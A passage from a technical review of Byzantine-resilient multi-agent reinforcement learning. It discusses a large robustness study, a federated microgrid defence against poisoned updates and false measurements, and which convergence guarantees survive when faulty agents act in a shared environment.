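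The study trained one team for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and five random seeds. It tested each team once without disturbances, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, for a total of 18 × 34 × 5 × 27 = 82,620 experiments. Six of the 13 disturbances affected what agents observed, six affected their actions, and one changed the environment.

Teams that cooperated well also tended to cope well with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. The crate example suggests why. If robot 2 lets go 20% of the time, carrying the crate still earns 0.8, so the best plan is the same as for an honest team, but if robot 2 always lets go, robot 1 needs a different plan.

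Performance under one kind of disturbance was a poor guide to performance under another. Results were less strongly related across disturbances to observations, actions and the environment than within each category. Disturbing one agent strongly also produced different results from disturbing all of them slightly. A robot fleet that has been tested with noisy sensors therefore still needs to be tested with a misbehaving robot.

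One finding more directly relevant to federated learning is that making all the agents use the same policy parameters often reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience, especially when the agents had different jobs. Li, Mao and colleagues still recommend sharing parameters among similar agents.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same measures to choose the settings. In a better test, they applied the settings to ERNIE, an existing method for making teams robust, and its robustness rose by 66%.

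None of these tests involved a complete takeover. When the researchers attacked a single agent's actions, its behaviour was a mixture of 20% harmful policy and 80% its own policy, whereas a Byzantine agent can be harmful all the time.

### Microgrids that share a power grid and a model

Microgrids are small power networks that can exchange electricity or disconnect and run alone. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, they share power lines and part of a neural network, so a fault can spread through the grid or through the model. The framework has a separate defence for each route.

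The server protects the model by trimming extreme updates and giving more weight to microgrids with high rewards and accurate attack detection. Each microgrid reports its own scores, so a Byzantine one could exaggerate them. A microgrid can protect the grid by disconnecting from its neighbours when its controller rates an attack as serious enough. Like robot 1 leaving the crate, the microgrid gives up the benefits of cooperation to avoid the harm.

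The simulations used four microgrids, each with either 30 or 118 connection points. The false updates in the poisoning test were about 22 to 131 times as far from the true gradient as a normal update, which made them easy to filter. The weighted rule reduced the error in the combined update by 98.6% compared with plain averaging. The test measured only this error, not how well the grid ran afterwards.

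The framework's stated guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the microgrids to be Byzantine. The simulated system has four microgrids, so the guarantee does not cover even one Byzantine microgrid.

On the larger network, 77.8% of the disconnections coincided with a real attack on the measurements. This figure is hard to interpret because attacks were so frequent. At each step without an attack, one began with probability 0.45, so if attacks lasted four steps on average, one was under way about 77% of the time anyway. The results on containment are more informative. When one microgrid disconnected, a neighbour also did so only 20.3% of the time, and the neighbours' operating costs rose by 1.66%.

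The simulated microgrids shared both a power grid and a model. The attackers falsified measurements and model updates, but no microgrid deliberately used its own batteries or power lines to harm its neighbours, so the simulations did not test the Byzantine actions that make a shared environment dangerous.

### Which guarantees carry over

The table compares what the earlier guarantees are worth in a shared environment with a trusted server.

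| Guarantee with separate copies | Byzantine agents only send false messages | Byzantine agents also act harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| The combined report stays near the honest average | Holds | Holds, but the honest average itself changes |
| Learning works if fewer than half the agents are Byzantine | Holds if honest agents have nearly the same goal | Does not hold in general |
| Larger batches reduce the damage | Holds | Does not hold for damage done by actions |
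| K honest agents learn about K times as fast as one | Does not hold in general | Does not hold in general |

Larger batches do not protect against harmful actions, because they only make the gradient estimate more precise for the altered environment. If robot 2 always lets go of the crate, a million attempts will give robot 1 a more precise estimate of its gradient in that situation, which is −0.4.

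The agents lose the speed-up even without an attack if they all learn from the same run. Averaging cancels noise only if the noise is independent across robots, as it is in separate warehouses. In one warehouse, a delivery that happens to go well can raise all ten estimates together. The honest reports may then agree closely, which makes false ones easier to filter, but their average can be as noisy as a single report.

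Policy gradient methods can still converge to a stationary point if the Byzantine agents follow a fixed rule, such as always blocking the same aisle, because the honest agents in effect face a different but stable environment. The resulting policy may be poor once someone removes the blockage. If the Byzantine agents change their behaviour as the team learns, the objective keeps changing too, and the earlier convergence theorems no longer apply.

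Sun and Wang's guarantee doesn't require an honest majority because it is a weaker guarantee. It compares the team's result with the security value, which is the best result achievable against the Byzantine agents actually on the team. If nine of ten robots are Byzantine, the guarantee still holds, but the security value may be close to zero.
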